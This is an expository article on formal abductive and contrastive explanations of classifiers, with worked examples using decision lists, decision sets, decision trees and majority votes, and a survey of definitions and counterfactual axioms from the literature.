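# Formal abductive and contrastive explanations of classifiers, local and global

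## Classifiers, rules and minimal sets

Formal explainability is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence in which an explanation of a classifier is a logical claim that one can prove or refute. A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a finite number of classes. For example, it might classify the description of an animal as "dolphin" or "not a dolphin". Local abductive and contrastive explanations answer questions about a single prediction, such as why the model classified a particular animal as a dolphin. Global abductive and contrastive explanations answer questions about a class, such as which combinations of characteristics always lead the model to predict "dolphin".

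The best-known explanation tools, such as LIME and Anchor, work differently. LIME samples inputs close to the one being explained and fits a simpler model to the sample. Anchor looks for a part of the input that makes the same class highly likely, whatever the rest of the input contains. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, describe an anchor as a probabilistic relative of their own kind of explanation, for which the probability is always 1. Marques-Silva (2022), in the survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, objects that the popular tools offer no guarantee, and cites an explanation that was consistent with both a declined loan application and an approved one. A proof that the explanation guarantees the class rules this out, but it requires access to the whole model in a form that a logical reasoner can work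 with.

### Inputs, instances and partial assignments

A classifier takes a fixed list of features as its input. Each feature has a domain, the set of values it can take. The feature space is the set of all combinations of one value from each domain, including any that no real object has. For example, three features with two values each and a fourth with three values give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 inputs.

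An instance is one complete input together with the class the model gives it. A partial assignment gives values to some of the features and leaves the rest open, as in {x1=0, x2=1}. An input agrees with a partial assignment if it has the same value on every feature in the assignment. With the four features above, six inputs agree with {x1=0, x2=1}, because x3 and x4 can vary. All 24 inputs agree with the empty assignment.

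A set of features such as {x1, x4} differs from a partial assignment because it contains no values. An instance supplies them, so for the input (0, 0, 1, 2), the set {x1, x4} gives the partial assignment {x1=0, x4=2}. Local explanations can therefore be sets of features, but global ones must be partial assignments because a question about a class comes with no instance. This also makes the global search larger, since four features with these domain sizes have 16 subsets but 108 partial assignments.

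### Lists, sets and trees

Rule-based models are convenient for studying these notions because a reader can check every claim about a small one by hand. A decision list is an ordered sequence of if-then rules. An input gets the class of the first rule whose condition it satisfies. The last rule has no condition, so every input gets a class.

Marques-Silva adapts a small decision list from a textbook, where the task is to decide whether an animal is a dolphin. The feature x1 stands for gills (1 if the animal has them), x2 for teeth (1 for many, 0 for few), x3 for a beak (1 if it has one) and x4 for length, with 0, 1 and 2 in place of the original lengths 3, 4 and 5. Class 1 means "dolphin". This is the animal list:

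| Rule | Inputs that the rule decides | Number of inputs | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| if x1=1 then 0 | x1=1 | 12 | 0 |
| else if x2=1 then 1 | x1=0, x2=1 | 6 | 1 |
| else if x4=1 then 0 | x1=0, x2=0, x4=1 | 2 | 0 |
| else 1 | x1=0, x2=0, x4=0 or 2 | 4 | 1 |

A rule in such a list applies only to inputs that no earlier rule has decided. The rule "If x2=1 then 1" decides only six of the 12 inputs with many teeth. The other six have gills, so the rule above has already given them class 0. The feature x3 occurs in no rule. Marques-Silva uses the instance (0, 0, 1, 2) with class 1 throughout, which has no gills, few teeth, a beak and the greatest length. None of the three conditions holds for it, so the last rule determines its class.

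The list accepts gill-less animals with few teeth at lengths 3 and 5 but rejects them at length 4, which presumably no zoologist would defend. A formal explanation describes the model's behavior, including oddities like this one, rather than facts about dolphins.

Removing "else" from the list turns it into an unordered rule set, which can have two defects. Rules for different classes may apply to the same input, which Marques-Silva calls overlap, or no rule may apply, which is a failure of coverage. The three conditional rules of the animal list, without their order and the final "else 1", have both defects. Eight of the 24 inputs satisfy rules for both class 0 and class 1, and four satisfy no rule. Marques-Silva reports a conjecture that learning rule sets free of both defects is computationally very hard.

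Restricting the form of the rules avoids the problem. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) defines a decision set as a collection of conditions together with a default class b, which is 0 or 1. An input that meets at least one condition gets class 1−b, and every other input gets b. Conditions that hold at the same time can't conflict, because they all lead to the same class, and the default ensures that every input gets a class.

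The three-feature rule set is a decision set of this form. It gives class 1 if (x=1 and y=1) or (x=0 and z=1), and otherwise the default class 0. Its features take the values 0 and 1, so there are eight inputs:

| x | y | z | Condition that holds | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | x=0 and z=1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | x=0 and z=1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
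| 1 | 0 | 1 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | x=1 and y=1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | x=1 and y=1 | 1 |

A decision tree classifies an input by a series of tests. Each inner node tests one feature, each branch below it stands for one or more values of that feature, and each leaf has a class. The branches at a node are mutually exclusive and together cover the feature's domain, so every input follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf, with no overlap or missing coverage. The three-feature rule set can be written as a tree that tests x at the root, then y if x=1 or z if x=0. The class is the value of the second feature tested.

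This tree and the rule set are different models of the same function, so any formal explanation of one is also a formal explanation of the other. Shih and colleagues make this point about probabilistic classifiers based on Bayesian networks. They explain the classifier's "decision function", which is the yes or no it gives for every input however it is implemented, rather than the probabilities behind it. The form of the model still greatly affects how long it takes to find an explanation.

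### For every input, for some input

The definitions in this field differ mainly in whether they speak of every input or of some input. Take the animal list. "Every input with x1=1 gets class 0" is true, as the 12 inputs in the first row of its table show. "Some input with x2=1 gets class 0" is also true, and the single input (1, 1, 0, 0) proves it. If κ(v) stands for the class of input v, and p for a partial assignment, the two patterns are:

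- for every input: ∀v [ v agrees with p → κ(v) = c ]
- for some input: ∃v [ v agrees with p ∧ κ(v) = c ]

A single input can prove a "some" claim or refute an "every" claim. Proving an "every" claim requires checking all the inputs that agree with p, or finding an argument that covers them together. The two kinds of claim are also linked by negation, which explains much of the relationship between abductive and contrastive explanations. If it is false that every input agreeing with p gets class c, then some input agreeing with p gets another class.

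### Weak, subset-minimal, minimum

If a set of feature values guarantees a class, adding more values doesn't change that. In the animal list, if x1=1 is enough for class 0, then so is {x1=1, x3=0}, even though the beak is irrelevant, and one could keep adding values until the explanation described the whole animal. Definitions therefore usually require an explanation to be minimal in one of two senses, which people easily confuse.

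An explanation is weak if it meets the condition in question but need not be minimal, as with {x1=1, x3=0}. It is subset-minimal if it meets the condition and no feature can be removed without violating it, as with {x1=1}. It is minimum if no other explanation has fewer features. A minimum explanation is always subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal explanation need not be minimum, as an example from Shih and colleagues shows. Their classifier decides on university admissions from four yes-or-no features: work experience, first-time application, a passed entrance exam and a good grade average. It admits a student with a "yes" on all four. Three smaller sets of these answers each guarantee that decision: work experience and good grades; work experience, a first application and the exam; and a first application, the exam and good grades. All three are subset-minimal because no feature can be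 removed from any of them, but only the pair is minimum.

Larger models show the same spread. Shih and colleagues also studied a classifier that predicts the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican, they found 30 subset-minimal sets of votes that guarantee his classification, only two of which have the smallest size, nine votes. Across all possible inputs, the classifier has 506 such explanations, each with 9 to 13 votes. Even Shih and colleagues are slightly inconsistent in their wording, since their introduction refers to the "smallest subset of features" but their formal definition requires only subset-minimality.

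To check that a set with k members is subset-minimal, it suffices to test the k subsets that lack a single member, rather than all 2^k − 1 proper subsets. Adding members to a set that meets the condition can't spoil it, so if any proper subset met the condition, at least one of those k subsets would too. Marques-Silva uses this shortcut for both kinds of local explanation. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) bases a procedure on it. The procedure starts with all the feature values of the instance, goes through them once, and drops each value whose removal leaves the class guaranteed. The resulting explanation is subset-minimal but may not be minimum, and it can depend on the order in which the features are tried.

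In logic, an implicant of a class is a partial assignment that guarantees the class. A prime implicant is an implicant that no longer guarantees the class if any feature's value is removed. In the three-feature rule set, {x=1, y=1, z=1} is an implicant of class 1 but not a prime one, since {x=1, y=1} is enough. The smaller set is prime because the input (1, 0, 0) satisfies {x=1} and (0, 1, 0) satisfies {y=1}, but both inputs have class 0.

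A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them, and a minimal hitting set has no proper subset that does the same. For the collection {a, b} and {b, c}, the minimal hitting sets are {b} and {a, c}. The set {a, b} also hits both, but it is not minimal because {b} is enough. The set {a, c} is subset-minimal but not minimum, because {b} has fewer elements. The local abductive explanations of an instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its local contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

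### Where the names came from

Marques-Silva traces recent work on formal explanation to two teams that started independently. In 2018, Shih and colleagues used prime implicants from the theory of Boolean functions to define the "prime-implicant explanation", or PI-explanation. This is a part of the instance that makes all the other features irrelevant to the decision and is subset-minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it does the same. Ignatiev and colleagues, in a 2019 conference paper, started from abduction, the search for hypotheses from which an observation would follow. Logic-based abduction starts with a background theory, a set of hypotheses and an observation. A solution is a subset of the hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the observation. For a classifier, the encoded model is the theory, the feature values of the instance are the hypotheses,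 and the predicted class is the observation. The hypotheses are always consistent with the theory, because the instance itself satisfies all of them. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out the same correspondence and concludes that an abductive explanation is a case of logic-based abduction with the solutions restricted to subset-minimal ones.

In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), Darwiche and Hirth renamed the PI-explanation a "sufficient reason" to fit it into a larger family of reasons. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) credits the term to that paper, though Darwiche and Hirth mention another work that also used it. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024), an earlier version of the 2025 paper, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues treat the names as corresponding to one another. For classifiers with yes-or-no features and two classes, "prime-implicant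 explanation", "abductive explanation" and "sufficient reason" can be read as the same thing. Some authors write the explanation as a partial assignment and others as a set of features, but given the instance, each form determines the other.

*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) distinguishes prime implicants, which depend only on the classifier as a whole, from abductive explanations, which must also be true of the instance being explained. In the three-feature rule set, {x=1, y=1} is a prime implicant of class 1 and explains why (1, 1, 0) gets class 1. It does not explain why (0, 0, 1) also gets class 1, because x and y are both 0 in that instance.

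The papers also differ on whether an "explanation" must be subset-minimal. Shih and colleagues and Darwiche and Hirth require this by definition, as do more recent papers such as *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), which defines minimum-size explanations separately. Ordyniak and colleagues leave minimality out of the definition and instead pose a subset-minimal and a minimum-size version of each problem. By their definition, the set of all features is always a local abductive explanation, which most of the other authors would deny. Here, as in Marques-Silva's work, an explanation must be subset-minimal unless it is called "weak".

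## Local abductive explanations: features that suffice for one prediction

A local abductive explanation answers the question of why a model gave one particular input its class. It is a set of features whose values settle the class on their own. Suppose the instance is the input v = (v₁, …, vₘ) with class c, and X is a set of features. Then X is a weak local abductive explanation of the instance if

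∀x [ (xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X) → κ(x) = c ]

This condition means that if the features in X keep the instance's values, the class stays the same for any combination of values of the other features. X is a local abductive explanation, rather than only a weak one, if it meets this condition and no proper subset of it does. We call any set that meets the condition sufficient for the prediction, whether or not it is minimal.

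Every instance has at least one explanation. The set of all features is always sufficient, because no other input matches the instance on every feature. Removing features from that set for as long as the remaining ones guarantee the class produces a subset-minimal explanation. The empty set would be sufficient only for a model that gives every input the same class, and Marques-Silva excludes such models by definition.

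### Why one removal at a time is enough

For any model, a superset of a sufficient set is also sufficient, because holding additional features fixed can only reduce the set of inputs that must have the same class. In the animal list, 12 inputs agree with (0, 0, 1, 2) on x1, four agree with it on x1 and x4, and two agree with it on x1, x3 and x4. Those two are among the four, so if all four have class 1, the two do as well.

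This is why we can test minimality by removing one feature at a time. If X is not sufficient without some feature, no subset of the remaining features is sufficient either. For a set of ten features, ten checks are enough, rather than one for each of the 1,023 proper subsets.

### Three animals

The animal list predicts class 0 if the animal has gills (x1=1), otherwise class 1 if it has many teeth (x2=1), otherwise class 0 if it has the middle length (x4=1), and otherwise class 1. The table shows three inputs, with {1, 4} short for {x1, x4}.

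| Input | Class | Features the list checks | Local abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 2) | 1 | 1, 2, 4 | {1, 4} |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | {1} and {2, 4} |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1, 2, 4 | {2, 4} |

For (0, 0, 1, 2), the four inputs with x1=0 and x4=2 all have class 1, so {1, 4} is sufficient. It is the only explanation because every sufficient set must contain both features. If x1 is free, it can be 1, which always gives class 0. If x4 is free, it can be 1, and (0, 0, 1, 1) has class 0. The explanation omits teeth, even though the list checks them, because an animal of this length without gills gets class 1 from the second rule if it has many teeth and from the last rule if it has few.

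The input (1, 0, 0, 1) has gills, and {1} is sufficient because gills always mean class 0. {2, 4} is also sufficient, because an animal with few teeth and the middle length gets class 0 from the first rule if it has gills and from the third if it doesn't. Neither x2=0 nor x4=1 is enough alone, because (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) both have class 1. So both explanations are subset-minimal, but only {1} is minimum.

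The rule that fired does not reliably give the explanation. For (0, 0, 1, 1), the third rule fires, but its condition, x4=1, is too weak because (0, 1, 1, 1) also satisfies it and has class 1. Adding the features tested along the way gives {1, 2, 4}, which is sufficient but too large, since the answer is class 0 with or without gills. For (1, 0, 0, 1), the explanation {2, 4} has no feature in common with the rule that fired.

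Other decision lists have the same problems as the animal list. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives a list in which the rule that fires has four conditions, but two are enough to guarantee the prediction. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a list, with six yes-or-no features, in which the conditions of the rule that fires are not enough. The first rule gives class 1 if x1=x3=1, and the second gives class 0 if x2=x4=x6=1. For the input (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), the second rule fires. But {2, 4, 6} doesn't guarantee class 0, because an explanation must also rule out the earlier rules, and an input with those values could still have x1=x3=1 and get class 1 from the first rule.

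### Why a set of features is enough

The formula uses the instance's values, but the output is only a set of features. The instance supplies the values, so the set means very little without it. In the three-feature rule set, {x, y} explains both why (1, 1, 0) gets class 1 and why (1, 0, 0) gets class 0. It stands for "x=1 and y=1" in the first case and "x=1 and y=0" in the second.

The shorthand also ties each feature to a single value, which can make an explanation narrower than it needs to be. In the animal list, x1=0 with a length of either 0 or 2 guarantees class 1, but the explanation of (0, 0, 1, 2) covers only length 2. Explanations are narrowed more when features are numerical. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, discuss a tree for predicting reoffending, where the usual kind of explanation would mention an age of exactly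 25. They prefer the tree's own condition, an age of 25 or under.

### Paths in decision trees

Decision trees have a reputation for being easy to interpret because the reasons for an input's class can be read from the tests on its path from the root. These tests always guarantee the class, unlike the condition of a fired rule in a decision list. A path is therefore always a weak explanation, but it is often far from minimal.

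The example that Marques-Silva uses in both his survey and the 2023 paper is a tree for tic-tac-toe positions. A tool designed to find optimal sparse trees, which trade off errors against size, produced it. There are five yes-or-no features, each with the value 1 if player x holds a certain square: the center (x1), top left (x2), bottom right (x3), bottom left (x4) and top right (x5). The tree has eight paths:

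| Tests on the path | Class | Features that suffice | Redundant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1=1 | 1 | {1} | 0% |
| x1=0, x2=0, x3=0 | 0 | {1, 2, 3} | 0% |
| x1=0, x2=0, x3=1, x4=1 | 1 | {3, 4} | 50% |
| x1=0, x2=0, x3=1, x4=0, x5=1 | 1 | {3, 5} | 60% |
| x1=0, x2=0, x3=1, x4=0, x5=0 | 0 | {1, 4, 5} | 40% |
| x1=0, x2=1, x4=1 | 1 | {2, 4} | 33% |
| x1=0, x2=1, x4=0, x5=1 | 1 | {2, 5} | 50% |
| x1=0, x2=1, x4=0, x5=0 | 0 | {1, 4, 5} | 25% |

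(For the last two paths Marques-Silva prints 60% and 40%, which must be a slip, since one or two features out of four make 25% or 50%.)

The input (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) follows the fourth path, which tests all five features, but {3, 5} is sufficient because when x3=x5=1, all eight combinations of the other three features lead to class 1. Written as a formula, the tree gives class 1 exactly when x holds the center, or holds at least one of top left and bottom right *and* at least one of bottom left and top right. Bottom right and top right satisfy the second condition by themselves. The tree also tests the center and the other two corners because which squares will determine the class isn't known in advance.

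Izza and colleagues studied how common this is. They call a path redundant if some of the features it tests can be dropped without losing the guarantee. They trained trees on many public datasets with two tools, ITI and IAI. They ran ITI, an older tool, with pruning to keep the trees shallow, and limited IAI, a commercial tool aimed at interpretable trees, to a depth of six. They also collected trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers.

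For most datasets, a significant percentage of the paths were redundant with both tools. On the more complex datasets, some paths had more than seven redundant features for every one in the explanation. Most of the textbook trees also had redundant paths. In the published trees from tools for optimal sparse trees, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant, with the tic-tac-toe tree the highest at six of eight. The depth limit probably reduced the share of redundant paths for IAI, since Izza and colleagues report that deeper trees would in most cases have had a larger share.

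They also prove that better learning can't remove the problem entirely. One example is the function of m yes-or-no features that is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Whichever feature a tree tests first, if the value is 1, the class is 1 and the path ends. If it is 0, the rest of the tree must compute the same function on the remaining m−1 features. The tree is therefore a chain, whatever the order of the tests, and its longest path to class 1 consists of m−1 zeros followed by a one. That path has m tests, but the last one alone is sufficient for the prediction. With 20 features, 19 of the tests are redundant, even in the smallest possible tree. The path to class 0 has the same length but no redundancy, because every feature must be 0.

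A tree has no redundant paths only if every path is a prime implicant of its class. The three-feature rule set has such a tree, which tests x and then either y or z, but Izza and colleagues argue that few functions have one.

An input may also have explanations made up entirely of features that its path doesn't test. In the tic-tac-toe tree, (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) follows a path that tests features 1, 2 and 4. It has four explanations, {2, 4}, {2, 5}, {3, 4} and {3, 5}, and the path tests neither feature in the last one. Izza and colleagues think {3, 5} offers little insight into why inputs on this path get class 1, so they look only for explanations within the path, which here leaves {2, 4}. That is reasonable for understanding the tree, but all four explanations are equally good for understanding the function, and a different tree for the same function might single out another of them.

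### How many explanations one prediction can have

Four is a small number. Consider a majority vote of 21 yes-or-no features, where the class is 1 if at least 11 of them are 1, and take the input in which all 21 are 1. If one holds k features at 1 and lets the rest vary, the rest might all become 0, which leaves k ones. So a set is sufficient exactly when it has at least 11 members, and subset-minimal when it has exactly 11. The number of ways to choose 11 features out of 21 is

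C(21, 11) = 21! / (11! × 10!) = 352,716.

Each of these sets is a local abductive explanation of the same prediction. They all have the same size, so asking for a minimum explanation doesn't narrow the choice. By Sperner's theorem, 352,716 is also the largest possible number of subsets of 21 elements such that none contains another, so no prediction by a classifier with 21 features can have more explanations.

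The number depends heavily on the margin of the vote. An input with k ones, where k is at least 11, has C(k, 11) explanations:

| Ones in the input | Explanations of class 1 |
|---|---|
| 11 | 1 |
| 12 | 12 |
| 15 | 1,365 |
| 21 | 352,716 |

In this model, the narrowest win has only one explanation, while the most decisive has hundreds of thousands, because a lopsided vote contains many smaller majorities and any of them would have been enough. The definition must let features vary together because, when all 21 features are ones, any ten can change without changing the class. Someone who varied them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

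### Is one explanation among many arbitrary?

If a prediction has 352,716 explanations, it seems arbitrary to present one of them as the reason for it. Even with only two, people could form different ideas of the model. One person might hear that (1, 0, 0, 1) is not a dolphin because it has gills, and another that it is not a dolphin because it has few teeth and the middle length. Whoever chooses the explanation could also pick the more convenient one. For example, a lender might pick a sufficient set that leaves out an embarrassing feature.

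One reply is that the explanations don't conflict, since each is a true statement about the model. In his survey, Marques-Silva applies this to what other researchers call the disagreement problem, which is that different explanation methods often give different answers for the same prediction. He writes that, from the formal point of view, these are simply different abductive explanations. That seems too generous to the other methods, since it holds only if their answers are sufficient. His own 2023 paper reports a test of the tool Anchor on boosted trees, which are models that combine many decision trees. On four of the five datasets, over 80% of the feature sets that Anchor returned were not sufficient, at least if every combination of values counts as a possible input.

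A more useful reply is to look at all the explanations together. Marques-Silva calls a feature necessary for a prediction if it belongs to every explanation, relevant if it belongs to at least one, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. For (1, 0, 0, 1) in the animal list, no feature is necessary, x1, x2 and x4 are relevant, and the beak is irrelevant. This classification doesn't depend on anyone's choice, but it requires care. In his six-feature list, Marques-Silva declares feature 2 irrelevant after noticing that {3, 4, 6} is sufficient without it, but finding one explanation without a feature shows only that the feature isn't necessary. {1, 2, 4, 6} is also sufficient, and it stops being so if any of its four features is removed. So feature 2 is relevant, and only features 4 and 6 are necessary.

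Another option is to list every explanation, which Ignatiev and Marques-Silva found feasible for most decision lists used in practice. For the unanimous vote, though, neither approach helps much. There are 352,716 sets, too many to read, and classifying the features shows only that all 21 are relevant and none is necessary. The informative explanation is that at least 11 of the features are 1, which is not a set of features. So although each explanation is still true, the objection does count against calling any one of them *the* reason.

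### Are sufficient sets too large to read?

A guarantee over every possible input may require many features. Explaining the unanimous vote takes 11 of the 21 votes. In the study of congressional votes by Shih and colleagues, the shortest explanations for one Republican had nine of the 16 votes. One of Marques-Silva's arguments against redundant paths and rules is that people can relate only a fairly small number of concepts at once, but this limit also applies to explanations without redundancy.

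Part of the answer is that the usual alternative is longer. A tree path or a full list of checks often contains a minimal explanation plus some features that make no difference. Izza and colleagues warn, for example, that unnecessary conditions might distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. Marques-Silva argues against allowing even a few extra conditions in a small tree, because if redundancy were acceptable, it would also be acceptable to offer the entire input as its own explanation. This is a fair point about the principle, although most people would tolerate one extra condition and not 50.

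When even a minimum explanation is long, the length comes from the model. If the shortest sufficient set has 11 features, then for any ten features, some input has the same values on those ten as the input being explained but gets another class. A shorter explanation would have to give up the guarantee, for instance by allowing a small proportion of exceptions. Sometimes a long list of features can be put more simply. If a function is 1 when any of m features is 1 and 0 otherwise, the only explanation of class 0 contains all m features, but "they are all 0" is easy to understand, however large m is. When the model has no such pattern, the reader needs the full list.

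## Local contrastive explanations: features whose change can alter one prediction

A local contrastive explanation answers the question of why a model did not give an input some other class. It is a set of features that one could change, leaving the rest of the input alone, so that the class changes too. For the input v = (v₁, …, vₘ) with class c, a set of features Y is a weak local contrastive explanation if

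∃x [ (xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside Y) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c ]

A weak contrastive explanation Y is a local contrastive explanation if no proper subset of Y meets the same condition. An input x that satisfies the formula is a witness for Y.

At least one change to the features in a local contrastive explanation Y gives another class, but other changes to the same features may not. By contrast, fixing the features in a local abductive explanation guarantees the class. Changing only the features in Y can alter the prediction exactly when the features outside Y are not sufficient for it, which is why each explanation of one kind is a minimal hitting set of all the explanations of the other kind.

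Every instance has at least one contrastive explanation, because changing all the features can produce any input, including one of another class. The empty set never qualifies. If changing features in a set Y can alter the prediction, so can changing features in any set that contains Y, since the same altered input is still allowed. One can therefore again test minimality by removing one feature at a time.

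*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) treats abductive explanations as answers to "Why?". Marques-Silva treats contrastive explanations as answers to "Why not?" and also to "How?", such as how a rejected applicant could get a different decision. Researchers study the "How?" question under the name "actionable recourse".

### The same three animals

The table gives the contrastive explanations of the three inputs to the animal list from the previous section.

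| Input | Class | Local contrastive explanations | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 2) | 1 | {1} | (1, 0, 1, 2) |
| | | {4} | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | {1, 2} | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| | | {1, 4} | (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 2) |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | {2} | (0, 1, 1, 1) |
| | | {4} | (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 2) |

The animal (0, 0, 1, 2) would get class 0 if it had gills (x1) or if its length (x4) had the middle value. Changing its teeth, its beak or both has no effect, so {1} and {4} are the only contrastive explanations. Marques-Silva finds the same two sets, but the inputs he cites as proof, (1, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 1), also differ from the instance in having no beak. A witness for {1} may differ from the instance only on x1, and a witness for {4} only on x4. The error does not change the result here because the beak never affects the class.

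No single change alters the prediction for (1, 0, 0, 1). Without gills, the animal still has few teeth and the middle length, so the third rule gives it class 0. If only its teeth or length change, it still has gills, so its class remains 0. Every contrastive explanation must therefore contain x1 and either x2 or x4.

In the majority vote of 21 features, the size of a contrastive explanation depends on the margin. An input with k ones, where k is at least 11, is no longer assigned class 1 once k − 10 of them become zeros. A contrastive explanation therefore has one feature when k is 11 and 11 features when k is 21. The abductive explanations have 11 features in both cases, so their size doesn't show how many features must change to alter the prediction.

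### When every feature in the set must change

Every feature in a subset-minimal set must change to alter the prediction. Suppose a witness for Y had the same value as the instance on some feature i in Y. It would then differ from the instance only on the other features in Y, so Y without i would also meet the condition, and Y would not be minimal. In a weak explanation, only some of the features need to change, and changing all of them can restore the original prediction.

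The three-feature rule set gives class 1 if x=1 and y=1, or if x=0 and z=1. The input (1, 0, 0) has class 0, and changing y gives (1, 1, 0), which has class 1. So {y} is a contrastive explanation and {x, y} is a weak one. But flipping both x and y gives (0, 1, 0), which has class 0, because the class depends only on z when x is 0. Someone who tested {x, y} only by flipping both features would wrongly conclude that changing features in this set can't alter the class. The only other subset-minimal explanation is {x, z}, where both features must flip to alter the class.

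*Contrastive Reasons*, from the documentation of PyXAI, a software library for explaining models, describes a check of this kind. The function flips every value in the set and returns "true" if the class changes. Applied to the rule set, it would reject {x, y}. That is correct under PyXAI's definition, which requires contrastive explanations to be subset-minimal, but wrong for weak explanations. It would accept {x, y, z}, because (0, 1, 1) has class 1, although that set is not minimal. A result of "true" therefore proves that the set is at least a weak explanation, but not that it is minimal. If the result is "false", the set may still be a weak explanation, but it cannot be a subset-minimal one.

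Repeating the flip test on smaller sets doesn't reliably show that a set is minimal either. If a model predicts class 1 when the number of ones is odd, flipping three features changes the class and flipping any two of them doesn't, so the set of three may look minimal. But each of the three features is a contrastive explanation by itself.

Features with more than two values have no single opposite, so PyXAI translates the input into yes-or-no variables. Without this kind of translation, one has to try the possible new values. In PyXAI's example with the COMPAS data on reoffending, a tree that takes 11 features has 46 yes-or-no variables, and the library finds 19 contrastive explanations for one person's prediction.

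### What the set leaves out

A subset-minimal set determines the new values of its features only if they all have two possible values, because each feature must then flip. For (0, 0, 1, 2), the explanation {4} does not specify which new length changes the class, although the middle length does and the shortest does not.

The definition also sets no limit on the size of the change. If a higher income would get a rejected loan applicant approved, {income} is a contrastive explanation whether the increase needed is $100 or $100,000. A set with fewer features may therefore require a much larger change than a set with more.

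The change also doesn't have to be one that a person could make. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, give age as an example and point out that excluding such features may leave no explanation. This happens with (1, 0, 0, 1) in the animal list. Both of its explanations contain gills, and if the animal has to keep them, no change to its teeth, beak or length will get it classified as a dolphin.

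Amgoud and Cooper conclude that an explanation is of no use to a human user if it guarantees that some change exists but doesn't specify it, which seems too strong. If {ethnicity} is a contrastive explanation of a refused loan, the applicant learns that changing ethnicity alone could change the model's decision, and this is important whatever the new value would have to be. The criticism is fair if the applicant wants to know what to do next.

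### Choosing the other class

The definition also leaves open which other class results. With two classes there is only one possibility, but with more, people often have a particular alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) describes such questions as asking why one thing happened rather than another, which it calls the foil. The targeted version of the definition builds the foil in. For a chosen class q other than c, Y is a weak targeted contrastive explanation if

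∃x [ (xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside Y) ∧ κ(x) = q ]

and a targeted contrastive explanation if it is also subset-minimal.

Amgoud and Cooper use a classifier that maps the temperature (hot, mild or freezing) and a friend's favorite activity (climbing, reading or skiing) to a place to take the friend. The output is the beach on every hot day, the mountain if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing, and the cinema in all other cases.

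On a hot day with a friend who likes reading, the classifier chooses the beach, and {temperature} is the only contrastive explanation. But changing the temperature alone can only switch the choice to the cinema. The explanation for why the classifier didn't choose the mountain is {temperature, activity}, because both have to change. So a targeted explanation can be larger than any untargeted one, although it is always a weak untargeted explanation.

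On a freezing day with the same friend, the prediction is the cinema, and there are two untargeted explanations: {temperature} and {activity}. Changing the temperature can change the prediction to the beach, and changing the activity to skiing changes it to the mountain. Amgoud and Cooper list only {temperature}, but their definition admits both. Only the targeted definition distinguishes the two sets by the new prediction each can produce.

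### From sets of features to alternative inputs

A counterfactual explanation, in the most common sense, is a complete alternative input that the classifier assigns to another class, usually the closest such input by some measure of distance. For example, if Alice earns $20,000 and was denied a loan, the counterfactual might be an application with an income of $35,000 and everything else the same, which would have been approved. The explanation includes the new values, the size of the change and the resulting class.

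The features on which a counterfactual input differs from the original always form a weak contrastive explanation. Whether that set is subset-minimal depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the number of changed features, the closest inputs give only the minimum contrastive explanations and omit longer ones. For (1, 0, 0) in the three-feature rule set, the closest input with another class is (1, 1, 0), which omits the explanation {x, z}. If distance is the total amount of change, the closest input may differ slightly on many features even though a large change to one of them would have been enough.

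*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) starts from a stricter idea from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, that "if A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true in all the closest possible worlds where A is true. For a classifier, with distance measured as the number of changed features, the resulting explanation joins all the closest inputs of another class with "or". For (0, 0, 1, 2), it amounts to "if the animal had gills or the middle length". Computing it requires finding every minimum contrastive explanation and every witness for each. There can be exponentially many witnesses, or infinitely many if a feature is real-valued.

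### Five types of counterfactual

Amgoud and Cooper state nine axioms that one might want counterfactual explanations to satisfy, and prove which of them are compatible. In their framework, an explanation is a partial assignment E. Success requires at least one explanation for every instance, Novelty allows E to contain only values that the instance doesn't have, and Strong Validity requires that every input agreeing with E gets a different class from the instance. From combinations of the axioms they derive five types of explanation, in two forms. Necessary reasons have the form "if it were not the case that E, the class would be different", and sufficient reasons have the form "if it were the case that E, the class would be different".

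| Form | Scope | Condition | Exists for every instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Global | every input that lacks at least one value in E gets another class | no |
| Necessary | Local | E is part of the instance, and every input that differs from it on exactly the features in E gets another class | no |
| Sufficient | Global | every input that agrees with E gets another class | yes |
| Sufficient | Local, "sceptical" | the same, and E contains only new values | no |
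| Sufficient | Local, "credulous" | E contains only new values, and putting them into the instance gives another class | yes |

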